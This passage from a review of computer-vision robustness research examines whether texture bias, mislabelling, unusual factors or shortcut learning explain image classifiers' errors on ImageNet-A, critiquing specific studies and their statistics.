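Geirhos and colleagues tested whether classifiers rely on shape or texture when the two conflict. They used style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the local patterns of another, to make 1,280 pictures from 16 everyday categories. The best-known example shows a cat with the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50 labelled it "Indian elephant" with 64% confidence, and its next two guesses were indri (a kind of lemur) and black swan.

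If $n_s$ answers match the shape and $n_t$ match the texture, the shape bias is

$$\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}$$

It was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. The instructions to the participants didn't favour either cue.

The formula leaves out the many answers that match neither cue. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) repeated the test with a ResNet-50, which named the texture's class for 48.4% of the pictures, the shape's class for 11.7%, and neither for the remaining 40%. When Kim and colleagues let convolutional networks choose from all of ImageNet's classes, the networks named the texture's class only 21% of the time on average, and the shape's class 4%. People also had trouble with the textures. Participants' agreement was 0.73 for shapes and 0.29 for textures, on a scale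 where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) raise further objections in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. Style transfer covers the background as well as the object, so the texture fills much more of the picture than the shape does. It also copies colours and pieces of outline along with the texture. The participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

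The test shows that ImageNet-trained networks tend to classify by texture when the texture filling the picture conflicts with the object's shape, but it doesn't show that they fail to detect the shape. Hermann and colleagues extracted more shape information from a network's later layers than its answers reflected.

### Where the preference comes from

Hermann and colleagues tested whether convolutional networks are bad at learning shape. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on pictures whose shape and texture matched different classes, labelled by shape for some networks and by texture for others. The networks learned to classify by shape about as easily as by texture. The preference for texture therefore seems to come mostly from the usual way of training on ImageNet.

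Random cropping is one cause of the reliance on texture. Standard training uses a random piece of each picture, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, and this piece often leaves out the object's outline. A ResNet-50 trained on central crops had a shape bias of 28.4%, compared with 19.5% for random crops. But its ImageNet accuracy was lower, at 70.7% instead of 76.6%.

Blurring the training pictures, distorting their colours or adding noise also raised the shape bias. Combining these changes with larger crops and longer training brought it up to 62.2%, with an ImageNet accuracy of 71.1%. So the preference for texture is partly a side effect of training choices that improve accuracy on ordinary pictures.

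### The claim that texture explains ImageNet-A

Natural photographs don't show cats with elephant skin, so to explain the errors on ImageNet-A by texture, researchers need to show that its photographs contain misleading textures. In *Err on the Side of Texture*, Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024) make the strongest claim of this kind, that over 90% of the photographs have a texture that doesn't match their true class. They began by noticing that photographs ResNet-50 had mislabelled "honeycomb" had similar textures, even though the objects in them were unrelated.

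Their method first measures how strongly a classifier connects each texture with each class. The team ran 362,880 computer-generated pictures of 56 textures, such as "striped" and "waffled", through the classifier. Let $N_{ij}$ be the number of pictures of texture $i$ that it labelled as class $j$. Two shares follow from these counts:

$$P_{ij}=\frac{N_{ij}}{\sum_j N_{ij}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad Q_{ij}=\frac{N_{ij}}{\sum_i N_{ij}}$$

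$P_{ij}$ is the share of striped pictures, say, that the classifier labels "zebra", and $Q_{ij}$ is the share of all "zebra" answers that come from striped pictures. The Texture Association Value is

$$\mathrm{TAV}_{ij}=P_{ij}\,(1-H_i)\,Q_{ij}\,(1-G_j)$$

Here $H_i$ is the entropy of the predictions for texture $i$, $-\sum_j P_{ij}\log P_{ij}$, which is zero if they all fall in one class and grows as they spread over more classes. $G_j$ is the corresponding entropy for class $j$ over the textures. Both entropies need scaling to run from 0 to 1, because otherwise the bracketed terms could be negative. If 80% of striped pictures are classified as "zebra", 60% of "zebra" predictions come from striped pictures, and the scaled entropies are 0.2 and 0.3, the value is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 0.27.

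The method then assigns one texture to each real photograph. If $\mathbf{p}(x)$ is the classifier's list of class probabilities for photograph $x$, and $\mathrm{TAV}_i$ is the list of values for texture $i$, the assigned texture is the $i$ that maximises

$$\frac{\mathbf{p}(x)\cdot\mathrm{TAV}_i}{\lVert\mathbf{p}(x)\rVert\,\lVert\mathrm{TAV}_i\rVert}$$

The method assigns each photograph the texture for which the classifier's typical output is most similar to its output for the photograph. Each class has a dominant texture, the one that the method assigns most often to ImageNet validation images with that label. For over 90% of ImageNet-A, the assigned texture differed from the dominant texture of the true class. For up to 60%, it also matched the dominant texture among validation images that received the same prediction as the misclassified photograph.

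### Why the 90% figure is weak evidence

The formula assigns a texture using only the classifier's output for the photograph. If a classifier labels a dragonfly "honeycomb" with 90% confidence, its output is almost the same as for any other confident "honeycomb" answer, so the formula gives the dragonfly the texture that goes with honeycombs, whatever its surface looks like. Because the ImageNet-A filter removed every photograph for which ResNet-50 had much confidence in the true class, a method that assigns textures from that model's outputs will nearly always find a mismatch.

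Random errors would produce about the same figure. With 56 textures and 1,000 classes, each texture is dominant for about 18 classes on average. If the textures were spread evenly and the classifier chose wrong answers at random, the wrong class would have a different dominant texture from the true class about 98% of the time. With only ten textures spread evenly, the figure would still be about 90%.

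The same circularity affects another of the paper's results, that accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures was up to 67 points higher when the assigned texture was the dominant one for the class. A correct answer tends to make the method assign the dominant texture, so the gap doesn't show that the texture produced the correct answer.

Hoak and colleagues checked the assigned textures against people's judgement. Ten graduate students each looked at 200 pictures and chose the best match from four textures, including the assigned one. They chose the assigned texture 61% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Agreement was over 90% for "hairy" and "fluffy" but only 13% for "cobwebbed".

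However, the students looked at pictures from ImageNet's validation set, most of which ResNet-50 classifies correctly. If the network correctly labels a picture "zebra", the method will probably assign stripes, and people will agree because zebras have stripes. The check provides little evidence about photographs that the network gets wrong. Repeating it on ImageNet-A, with the dominant texture of the true class among the four options, would be much more informative.

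Hoak and colleagues also report that the network's outputs for texture pictures resemble its outputs for ImageNet-A more than its outputs for ordinary ImageNet pictures. They conclude that the ImageNet-A photographs are more textured. But the texture pictures and ImageNet-A are both unlike the training data, and the outputs may be similar because the network tends to choose the same few classes for any unfamiliar picture.

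### A comparison that would settle it

The 90% figure also needs a baseline. The easiest way to get one would be to apply the same method to ResNet-50's ordinary errors on ImageNet, leaving out confusions between classes that look alike, which often share a texture.

A proper test needs judgments of texture that don't depend on the classifier. People who don't know the classifier's answers could judge the textures by eye, as annotators have done for errors on ordinary ImageNet pictures. They would need to judge ImageNet-A, ordinary errors on the same 200 classes, and photographs that the filter discarded. If texture explains what is special about ImageNet-A, unusual textures should be most common there, and they should resemble the texture of the class the classifier wrongly chose more often than that of a wrong class picked at random.

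### Training networks to rely less on texture

If misleading textures caused most of the errors, a network that relied less on texture should do better on ImageNet-A. Geirhos and colleagues trained such a network on ImageNet pictures, each repainted in the style of a randomly chosen painting so that texture no longer predicted the class. This raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%.

When Hendrycks and colleagues tried this kind of training, accuracy on ImageNet-A rose only from 2.17% to 2.30%, or about 10 more photographs out of 7,500. Some other training methods raised the same network's accuracy by up to about 5 percentage points.

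The stylised-training result is still not decisive, because the method also lowers accuracy on ordinary images. *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2020) reports that a ResNet-50 trained on stylised pictures scored 2.4% on ImageNet-A, against 2.0% for the standard network, but only 60.2% on ordinary ImageNet, against 76.4%. Networks that weak usually score close to chance on ImageNet-A, so a benefit from using shape could be hard to see.

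Li, Yu and colleagues got better results by training networks to use both shape and texture. Their training included pictures in which the two conflicted, and a chimpanzee with the texture of a lemon was labelled 80% chimpanzee and 20% lemon. Accuracy on ImageNet-A rose from 7.4% to 12.6% for ResNet-152 and from 2.0% to 3.5% for ResNet-50. This is some evidence that a better balance of cues helps. But ResNet-152 also gained 1.2 points on ordinary ImageNet pictures. Since small gains there usually go with much larger ones on ImageNet-A, much of the improvement may come from the network being better in general.

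In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) compared 48 ResNet-50s trained in different ways. Only networks with a strong texture bias did clearly better on ImageNet-A, the opposite of what the texture explanation predicts. Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that the misleading cues may have more to do with shape. Differences in general accuracy could also explain the result, because the networks with more shape bias were less accurate on ordinary pictures too.

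### Suppressing one cue at a time

The title of Burgert and colleagues' paper contradicts that of Geirhos and colleagues. Burgert's group weakened one cue at a time, rather than setting cues against each other, and measured how much accuracy a network kept. To disrupt global shape, they cut each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. To disrupt local shape, they shuffled a 6 by 6 grid, with pieces about 37 pixels wide. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the picture to greyscale.

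The test used 800 ImageNet pictures from 16 categories. Twenty people also took part and saw each picture for a fifth of a second. The table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on the unedited pictures:

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
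| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape. This fits the BagNet results, since small patches can contain local shape. It also suggests that the early experiments attributed some of the effect of local shape to texture. The difference between the two ResNet-50s again shows how much depends on training.

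But the edits weren't equally strong. By the team's own measures, smoothing left about half of the texture, while shuffling a 6 by 6 grid left only about 18% of the shape. This may explain some of the difference between 80% and 28%.

Shuffling also adds artificial edges where the pieces meet. When the team drew the edges from an 8 by 8 shuffle onto unshuffled pictures, the basic ResNet-50 kept 54% of its accuracy, compared with 7% after the full shuffle. The edges could therefore account for nearly half of the drop in that case. Modern training often involves pasting or erasing image patches, which may have prepared the newer networks for such edges.

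The choice of pictures matters even more when applying the results to ImageNet-A. The team mostly picked pictures that a ResNet-50 classified with the highest confidence, so the experiment shows which cues support correct answers on easy pictures, but not which cues lead to wrong answers on hard ones.

Texture mattered more when the team tested all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The average class kept 62% of its accuracy after smoothing and 24% after the 6 by 6 shuffle, and 88% of classes depended more on local shape than on texture. Stingrays and American alligators were among the classes that depended unusually heavily on texture. Both also appear in well-known failures, in which a stingray was labelled "volcano" by a network and a swimming alligator received erratic labels. Patterned skin could well be harder to recognise by texture when it is partly under water, though this is only a guess from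 two examples.

In a 2026 reply to both sides, Kim and colleagues also found that ResNet-50 has no clear preference for texture. They made 6,000 pictures that each show either a shape or a texture by itself, and scored networks by the rank of the correct class, giving 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and 1/100 for hundredth. Texture accounted for 0.49 of ResNet-50's combined score, compared with 0.77 on the older conflict pictures. The team chose ten classes with distinctive shapes and ten with distinctive textures, and a different choice could have shifted the balance. Because each picture contained only one cue, the result doesn't show which cue the network would follow when the two conflict.

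Networks don't always favour fine detail, even when texture defines the classes. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied pictures of textiles, tissue samples and similar material. Their networks relied mostly on coarse variations, such as shading, although finer patterns were better predictors. Removing the coarsest variations from both training and test pictures raised accuracy by up to 10%.

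### Colour

Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate sensitivity to colour with a photograph that a network labelled "banana" with high confidence. When they changed its colours, the network classified it correctly. Unlike the assigned textures, this is an experiment, because the shape and scene stayed the same. But they chose this single photograph as an illustration, and almost any edit will correct a few misclassified photographs by luck.

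On average, networks depend on colour much less than on shape. In Burgert and colleagues' test, the basic ResNet-50 kept 92% of its accuracy on greyscale images, and CLIP kept 98%. But, as with hummingbird feeders, a network could recognise nearly all bananas without colour and still classify other yellow things as bananas.

Colour alone probably causes few of these errors, because networks did very badly on pictures in which the team had suppressed both shape and texture. It probably combines with other cues, as when a network labelled green cucumber with apple-like edges a Granny Smith. Colour may also be part of what earlier tests counted as texture. When Hermann and colleagues distorted the colours of training pictures, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 25.8%, with no loss of accuracy on ImageNet.

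Researchers could measure how many errors on ImageNet-A depend on colour by recolouring all 7,500 photographs and counting how many a network then classifies correctly. They would also need to try other edits of similar strength, such as changes in contrast, to see how many errors any edit would correct.

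## Labelling what is unusual in each misclassified image

Experiments on framing, backgrounds, companion objects and texture change one property of a picture and measure the effect on the classifier's answer. Researchers can also have people note whatever looks unusual in thousands of unedited pictures, then count which of those properties are most common among the pictures a classifier gets wrong. Counting can't prove that a property caused an error, but it lets researchers compare many possible causes on the same pictures and provides a baseline of ordinary errors.

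### Sixteen ways to differ from a typical picture

For *ImageNet-X*, Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022) asked trained annotators to describe all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and 12,000 of the training images. It is hard to say what is unusual about an image seen alone, so the annotators compared each one with three prototypes, the images of the same class that a ResNet-50 had classified correctly with the highest confidence. The annotators could tick any of 16 factors of variation, which are named ways an image can differ from typical images of its class. They also described the difference in a sentence, such as "cow in water at the beach".

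Most of the factors mean what their names suggest: background, colour, pattern, shape, style, partial view, multiple objects, and an object or picture that is smaller, larger, brighter or darker. Pose also covers where the object is in the frame. Texture means the object's own surface is different, as with a sheared sheep. Subcategory means an unusual type within the class, such as a minivan among cars. One factor covers objects partly hidden by another object, and a separate one covers objects partly hidden by a person.

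Annotators ticked more than two factors per picture on average, and ticked pose and background for most pictures. To find the main difference, the team used a language model to compare the annotator's sentence with the names of the ticked factors, and took the closest match as the picture's top factor.

### The error ratio

The team's main measure is the error ratio:

$$\text{error ratio}=\frac{1-\text{accuracy on pictures with the factor}}{1-\text{overall accuracy}}=\frac{P(\text{factor}\mid\text{error})}{P(\text{factor})}$$

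The two fractions are equal by Bayes' rule, as in the example of dragonflies among leaves. A ratio of 1 means the factor is as common among errors as among all pictures.

A vision transformer with 84% accuracy had error ratios between 2.02 and 2.11 for texture, subcategory and occlusion (an object partly hidden by something else). It misclassified 16% of all pictures, so a ratio of 2.1 for texture means that it misclassified about 34% of the pictures with an unusual texture. A ResNet-50 had a texture ratio of 2.48. If its overall accuracy was the usual 76%, it misclassified about 60% of those pictures.

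Youbi Idrissi and colleagues examined about 2,200 models and found much the same pattern across architectures and training methods. The table gives the number of validation pictures for ten of the factors. The last column is based on a plot of 209 of the models.

| Factor | Pictures with the factor ticked | Pictures with it as top factor | Do most models do worse on these? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | 39,862 | 15,031 | No |
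| Background | 35,467 | 14,743 | No |
| Pattern | 15,401 | 5,938 | No |
| Colour | 12,995 | 6,138 | No |
| Subcategory | 3,606 | 586 | Yes |
| Shape | 1,889 | 675 | Yes |
| Multiple objects | 1,837 | 41 | Yes |
| Partial view | 1,504 | 640 | No |
| Texture | 878 | 283 | Yes |
| Hidden by another object | 219 | 80 | Yes |

A factor with a high ratio can still be a rare cause of error. The vision transformer makes about 8,000 errors on the 50,000 pictures. With a ratio of 2.1, texture would be the top factor in only about 95 of those errors, or 1.2%. Even if all five weak factors in the table had a ratio of 2.1, one of them would be the top factor in only about 7% of errors.

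These counts also give a rough human baseline for the claim by Hoak and colleagues that over 90% of ImageNet-A has mismatched texture. Annotators ticked texture for 1.8% of ordinary pictures, and at a ratio of 2.1, texture would be present in 3.7% of ordinary errors. The 90% and 3.7% figures aren't directly comparable, because Hoak and colleagues list "striped" as a texture, but it would count as a pattern in ImageNet-X. Annotators ticked pattern for 31% of pictures, but models do no worse on the pictures where pattern is the top factor.

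A high texture ratio does not show that the classifier relies on texture. A sheared sheep has a different outline as well as a different surface, so a classifier that relied on shape might also fail to recognise it. The cue-conflict and suppression tests examine whether a classifier relies on texture.

### Why backgrounds look harmless here

Swapping backgrounds lowered accuracy by 6 to 19 points in controlled experiments, but the models tested in ImageNet-X do no worse than usual on pictures whose top factor is background. The two results are compatible because they involve different kinds of background.

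Annotators ticked "background" for 71% of the pictures. They had only three prototypes to compare against, so almost any outdoor scene differed from them. If the prototypes show hens in a barn, a hen on a lawn has a different background, even though lawns are normal places for hens. The "background" label therefore covers a few misleading backgrounds and many harmless ones.

Choosing one top factor per picture also affects the result. If a sheep is both sheared and in a new place, the annotator will probably mention the shearing, so texture becomes the top factor. Background is mostly the top factor in pictures where nothing more striking was unusual, so those pictures should be fairly easy to classify.

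There is also an arithmetical reason why common factors can't have high ratios. Suppose that a factor doubles the error rate and is present in a share $p$ of pictures. Its error ratio is

$$\frac{2}{1+p}$$

because the pictures with the factor also raise the overall error rate. For a factor in 0.6% of pictures the ratio is 1.99, but for one in 71% it is only 1.17. This can shrink a ratio towards 1 but can't push a harmful factor below 1, so it is at most part of the explanation.

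### How reliable are the factor labels?

Because ResNet-50 chose the prototypes, they may be typical mainly in the cues that ResNet-50 uses. If the network recognises sheep by their fleece, the pictures it classifies most confidently will show plenty of fleece, and a sheared sheep will stand out more than one with an odd outline. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues reply that 115 more accurate models averaged 99.4% accuracy on the prototypes. This shows that the prototypes are easy to classify, but many other pictures are just as easy. Meding found that a range of convolutional networks all classified the same 46% of the validation set correctly.

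After a trial period in which several people reviewed a subset, one annotator labelled each picture, so there is no direct measure of how far annotators agree. Comparing the training and validation pictures provides an indirect check. Annotators ticked "pattern" for 57% of the training pictures and 31% of the validation pictures. The two sets are too alike for patterns to be nearly twice as common in one, so annotators probably used the word differently in the two rounds. The figures for "texture" were more stable, at 2.4% of the training pictures and 1.8% of the validation pictures.

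The language model's choice of top factor is another weak point. Annotators ticked "multiple objects" for 1,837 pictures, but it became the top factor for only 41, probably in part because people describe the extra object by name ("a dog next to the chair"), which doesn't closely resemble the phrase "multiple objects". Such small groups also make the ratios imprecise. With 80 pictures, a measured ratio of 2.1 is compatible with a true ratio from about 1.5 to 2.7.

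The mix of classes also affects the ratios. Pictures of dogs vary more than average in pose and less in colour and shape, while household goods and clothing vary more in colour and pattern. If unusual textures are most common in classes that are hard to classify for other reasons, texture will have a high ratio even if it causes no errors. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues partly address this by dividing the classes into 17 broad groups. The vision transformer's weaknesses differed between groups. For example, its errors on boats and snakes were associated with occlusion, and its errors on dogs with multiple objects and differences between breeds. Comparing pictures within the same class would be a stricter test.

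The most serious problem is wrong labels. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues checked the original ImageNet labels against a corrected set and found that the labels were least accurate for images with the same factors that models did worst on. We would expect this, because if a goat is labelled "sheep", an honest annotator who compares it with three sheep will mark its texture, shape or subcategory as different, and a classifier that answers "goat" will be counted as wrong.

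Wrong labels could make a classifier seem to have trouble with unusual textures when it has none. Suppose that 2% of all labels are wrong, but 15% are wrong among pictures with an unusual texture. Suppose also that the classifier is marked wrong on every mislabelled picture and errs on 14.3% of the others, whatever their texture. Its measured error rate would be 16% overall and 27% on unusual textures, which gives an error ratio of 1.7.

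Wrong labels are common enough to be a concern. Volkov and colleagues relabelled the whole validation set and found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect. Their annotations are public and cover the same 50,000 pictures as ImageNet-X, so anyone could recompute the error ratios with the better labels.

### Comparing models by their ratios

The error ratio is relative to each model's own error rate, so it is awkward for comparing different models. If a factor lowers accuracy by 18 points, the ratio is 2.1 for a model with 84% accuracy but 1.5 for one with 66%. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) reports lower error ratios on ImageNet-X for CLIP models than for networks trained on labelled pictures. CLIP models used without further training are usually less accurate on ImageNet, so some of the difference may come from their higher error rate on typical pictures.

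The same caution applies to the only part of ImageNet-X that changed the models. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues trained many ResNet-50s that differed only in how strongly the training pictures were cropped, recoloured or blurred. With more blur, texture and subcategory became less common among the errors, and pose became more common. Stronger colour changes lowered the ratios for colour and lighting but raised the ratio for pose. The blur result suggests that some errors on unusual textures come from relying on fine detail. But heavy blur may also cause new errors on typical pictures, which would lower the texture ratio without correcting any texture errors.

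### The expert review

ImageNet-X's labels describe only the picture, not the classifier's answer. A picture of a stingray would have the same factors whether a classifier labelled it "volcano" or "electric ray", although the second mistake is far more understandable. Vasudevan and colleagues looked at the picture and the answer together. They used a vision transformer with three billion parameters and 20,000 validation pictures on which earlier researchers had judged the answers of 70 older models.

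The model made 676 apparent errors. In 221 of them, it gave a label that no earlier reviewer had considered, and each of the five panel members judged these separately. When they disagreed, they discussed the picture and then voted. In one case, the model gave the label "taxi" to a yellow car with no other sign of being a taxi. The panel identified the city from a bridge in the background, searched for pictures of its taxis, found the same car and number plate design, and accepted the label.

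The panel removed 140 of the 221 from the list of errors, and a second pass over everything that was left removed another 158, for a total of 298 that were correct, unclear or mislabelled. The panel divided the remaining 378 errors into four categories:

| Category | What the panel meant by it | Errors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained | The model confused two similar kinds of thing | 242 | 64.0% |
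| Fine-grained, outside the label set | The object resembles the answer but has no ImageNet class of its own | 54 | 14.3% |
| Spurious correlation | The answer isn't plausibly in the picture, or doesn't resemble the labelled object | 52 | 13.8% |
| Non-prototypical | The object is an unusual example of its class and looks like something else | 30 | 7.9% |

The panel also judged about 40% of the errors to be "major", meaning that someone who knew the classes would find the answer obviously wrong. A second model, which made 249 errors, had almost the same mix of categories. So did a sample of errors on ImageNet-v2, but only 53 of those remained as genuine errors, enough to detect only a large difference.

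These are the remaining errors of very accurate models, which classified about 98% of the pictures correctly after the corrections. A weaker network such as ResNet-50 makes many more errors, and its mix of errors could be quite different.

The boundary between the two smallest categories is also uncertain. "Spurious correlation" is partly a catch-all, because it includes any answer that resembles neither the labelled object nor anything else in the picture. The panel inferred by eye that surrounding cues might have misled the model, but didn't remove the cues to check.

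One of its own examples fits two categories. The model labelled a hammer "shovel", and the panel put the error down to spurious correlation because the hammer was standing upright outdoors, as were the shovels in the ten most similar training pictures. But the picture was also a very unusual one of a hammer, since no other hammer in the validation set was upright or even outdoors. Moving just 12 such pictures from the spurious category to the non-prototypical one would make the non-prototypical category the larger of the two. The figures of 13.8% for spurious correlation and 7.9% for non-prototypical images therefore don't show whether misleading cues or rarity matters more.

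### Automating the review

Five experts can't review every error of hundreds of models, so Peychev and colleagues wrote a program that sorts errors into nearly the same categories, and applied it to 962 models. For each error, the program checks the possible explanations in a fixed order, starting with the least serious, and stops at the first that fits.

After accepting answers that match an overlapping class or another object in the picture, the program checks for fine-grained errors. The researchers had sorted most of ImageNet's classes into 161 groups whose members an untrained person might confuse, and a wrong answer from the same group as the correct class counts as fine-grained. For objects outside the label set, the program uses CLIP to find the ten most similar training pictures. If any of them belongs to the same group as the wrong answer, CLIP chooses the best description from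 a longer list, including names that aren't ImageNet classes. The error counts as fine-grained if CLIP chooses one of those names. One example is a butterflyfish that a classifier labels "rock beauty", a similar fish.

Non-prototypical errors come directly from the panel's list of only 36 pictures. That list omits an unusual picture if the panel's two strong models both classified it correctly, even if hundreds of weaker models misclassified it.

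An error counts as spurious if it matches one of the 1,019 pairs of classes listed as "often" appearing together, though a pair needs only two pictures to be listed. Any error that fits none of these categories is labelled a "model failure", which means only that the program did not identify a cause.

Of the 378 errors that the panel had categorised, the program left 62 unexplained and agreed with the panel on 73% of the rest, mostly on fine-grained errors. The two rarely agreed on spurious correlations. Of the 52 errors that the panel put in that category, the program put 7 there too, left 23 unexplained and assigned 22 to one of the two kinds of fine-grained error. The program labelled 31 errors as spurious in total. If it had picked those 31 at random, about 4 would have matched the panel's. It did better on the second model, where 8 of its 22 spurious errors matched and about 3 would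 have done so by chance.

Some of the disagreement is due to the panel. Peychev and colleagues reviewed the 85 errors that the program had explained differently from the panel and found the panel's category clearly better in only 32. Still, the program's share of "spurious" errors and the panel's share measure rather different things.

### The program's results on ImageNet-A

Peychev and colleagues also ran the program on ImageNet-A. They skipped the check for other objects because each photograph is supposed to show only one class. They also skipped the check for non-prototypical examples because the panel hadn't reviewed these photographs.

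Fine-grained confusions explained up to 47% of the errors on animals and other organisms, compared with up to 88% on ordinary ImageNet pictures. Hendrycks and colleagues chose the 200 classes to avoid such confusions, but they can still appear because the program's groups can be broad, with up to 31 classes in one.

Spurious correlations explained at most 6.2% of errors on ImageNet-A, apparently among the classes of man-made objects. The maximum for those classes on ordinary ImageNet was 15%. Even for the best models, the program could explain only about half of the errors on ImageNet-A. It explained a smaller share for less accurate models, including the kind that the photographs were chosen to defeat.

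The program can miss errors that come from misleading context, so 6.2% is not their share of the total. It counts an error only if the wrong answer and the labelled class are a pair that appears together. The lynx on a wooden bridge that a network labelled "park bench" would count only if lynxes and park benches had appeared together in at least two of the pictures used to find the pairs. An animal in an unusual place is, almost by definition, seldom seen with the things that belong there. On ordinary ImageNet the program can sometimes avoid this problem, because a picture may have several labels and the bench or the mountains may be one of them, but each photograph in ImageNet-A has only one label. Snow, like bird feeders, can't be part of any pair.

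However, 6.2% is well above chance. With 1,019 pairs among 1,000 classes, a wrong label chosen at random would complete a pair only about 0.2% of the time. So some of these classifiers seem to predict an object that usually accompanies the one in the photograph.

The result is even weaker evidence about rarity. Peychev and colleagues expected few non-prototypical examples in ImageNet-A, partly because people had selected its pictures for quality, so they skipped the step of identifying such examples. But a sharp, well-lit photograph can show a very unusual hammer. The omitted category is the one that should be large if a long-tail explanation is right, and its errors presumably ended up among the fine-grained or unexplained ones. The unexplained half is therefore not evidence for or against either general explanation.

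### Labelling with vision-language models

Vision-language models, which process pictures and text together, can now generate candidate class labels and descriptions of what is unusual in a photograph. Having a model do most of the labelling is the obvious way to cover all 7,500 photographs in ImageNet-A, and tens of thousands of discarded ones for comparison.

Multimodal language models are already useful as assistants to annotators. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, took pictures on which GPT-4o disagreed with their trained annotators and showed the annotators the competing labels without saying where each had come from. The annotators adopted GPT-4o's label or added it to their own in about half of the cases and rejected it in the rest, so the model wasn't good enough to replace them.

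Volkov and colleagues used similar help to mark a few special properties of objects as well as their classes. Among pictures with one correct label, 410 show a toy, drawing or other imitation, and 284 can be classified only by reading some text. On the imitations, their accuracies convert to error ratios of 1.9 for EfficientNetV2, a convolutional network trained on labelled pictures, and 1.4 for the largest SigLIP 2. On the pictures with text, the ratios are 1.6 and 0.4. Text pictures are therefore harder than average for EfficientNetV2 and easier than average for SigLIP 2, whereas ImageNet-X found nearly the same weaknesses in every kind of model. These properties are too rare to explain many errors, but wrong labels are much less likely to explain the differences, because the team had corrected the labels.

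A model used to label pictures may make the same mistakes as the classifier it is meant to help explain. Kisel and colleagues' annotators identified a T-shirt, sunglasses and a bubble in one picture, but GPT-4o and SigLIP 2 both answered "scuba diver", and three image classifiers answered "snorkel". If GPT-4o were the annotator, its description might include a diver, and the classifiers' answer would seem almost correct. Vision-language models can also be too vague. *When VLMs Meet Image Classification* (2025) found that they sometimes answer "snake" when the permitted labels include only specific kinds of snake, such as sea snake.

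Automatic labelling also makes it easy to find patterns that are due to chance. In *HiBug2*, Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025) had GPT choose attributes of the object, the background and the whole picture, and tag every picture of five kinds of bear in ImageNet. Their program then listed the combinations of three tags on which accuracy was at least 20 points below average. It found 1,086 for a ResNet-18, 499 for CLIP and 384 for BLIP, another model trained on images and text. In one plausible case, the ResNet-18 had trouble telling white teddy bears from polar bears.

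But a combination needed only ten pictures to qualify. If a classifier is right 78% of the time, about 5% of random groups of ten pictures will score at least 20 points below that by luck, and there can easily be thousands of three-tag combinations. Chen and colleagues argue that a few wrong tags hardly change a group's average accuracy. That is reasonable if the wrong tags are random, but less so if GPT tends to mistag the same confusing pictures that the classifier gets wrong. Retraining gives better evidence that the combinations are informative. Adding about 500 pictures chosen to match the worst combinations raised the ResNet-18's accuracy from 78.0% to 83.9%, while adding the same number of random pictures raised it to 81.7%.

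Researchers can also test a labelling method by planting a fault and checking whether the method finds it. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) added blur, snow, rain and black bars to pictures of dogs. They took the pictures' CLIP-style features, subtracted the average for each breed, and grouped the pictures by what remained, so that the groups would reflect the surroundings more than the dog. GPT-5 mini then listed what ten pictures from each group had in common. The method could identify the planted faults in the dog pictures. On military vehicles, which appear in less varied surroundings, the descriptions of different groups overlapped, and the team concluded that the method isn't ready to run without people.

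Descriptions of natural errors still identify only correlations, unlike planted faults, whose causes are known. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) also automates the experiments. Its agent proposes a visual attribute that a model may depend on, tests the proposal, and revises it when the results don't fit.

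## Shortcut learning as an explanation

Shortcut learning is a general explanation for errors involving backgrounds, companion objects and textures. On this account, natural adversarial photographs are those in which the cues classifiers rely on do not indicate the correct label.

### What counts as a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on the training data and on new data of the same kind, but fails on data that differ systematically from the training data, where the intended rule still works. Overfitting is different because an overfitted rule fits the training data but fails even on new data of the same kind.

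"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" illustrates the problem with a network that has to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and moons are smaller and always at the top left or bottom right. A rule based on shape, location or the number of white pixels would therefore work on test pictures arranged the same way. A simple three-layer network learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the stars and moons moved elsewhere.

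The training pictures don't indicate that shape is the right cue to use. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) makes the general point that two accounts of how the data arose can fit the training set equally well but imply that different cues will stay reliable. Whether a cue counts as a shortcut therefore depends partly on what people intended and on how the new data differ from the training set.

The field has no agreed formal definition, as *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) points out. One candidate comes from *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), on a problem outside vision. If $y$ is the label, a cue is spurious when

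$$z_{\text{spurious}} \not\perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{ in training, but } \ z_{\text{spurious}} \perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{ in use}$$

During training, the cue adds information about the label beyond what the core features provide, and afterwards it adds none. This fits a cue that becomes useless but not quite one that becomes misleading, because a background that reliably indicates the wrong class still carries information about the label.

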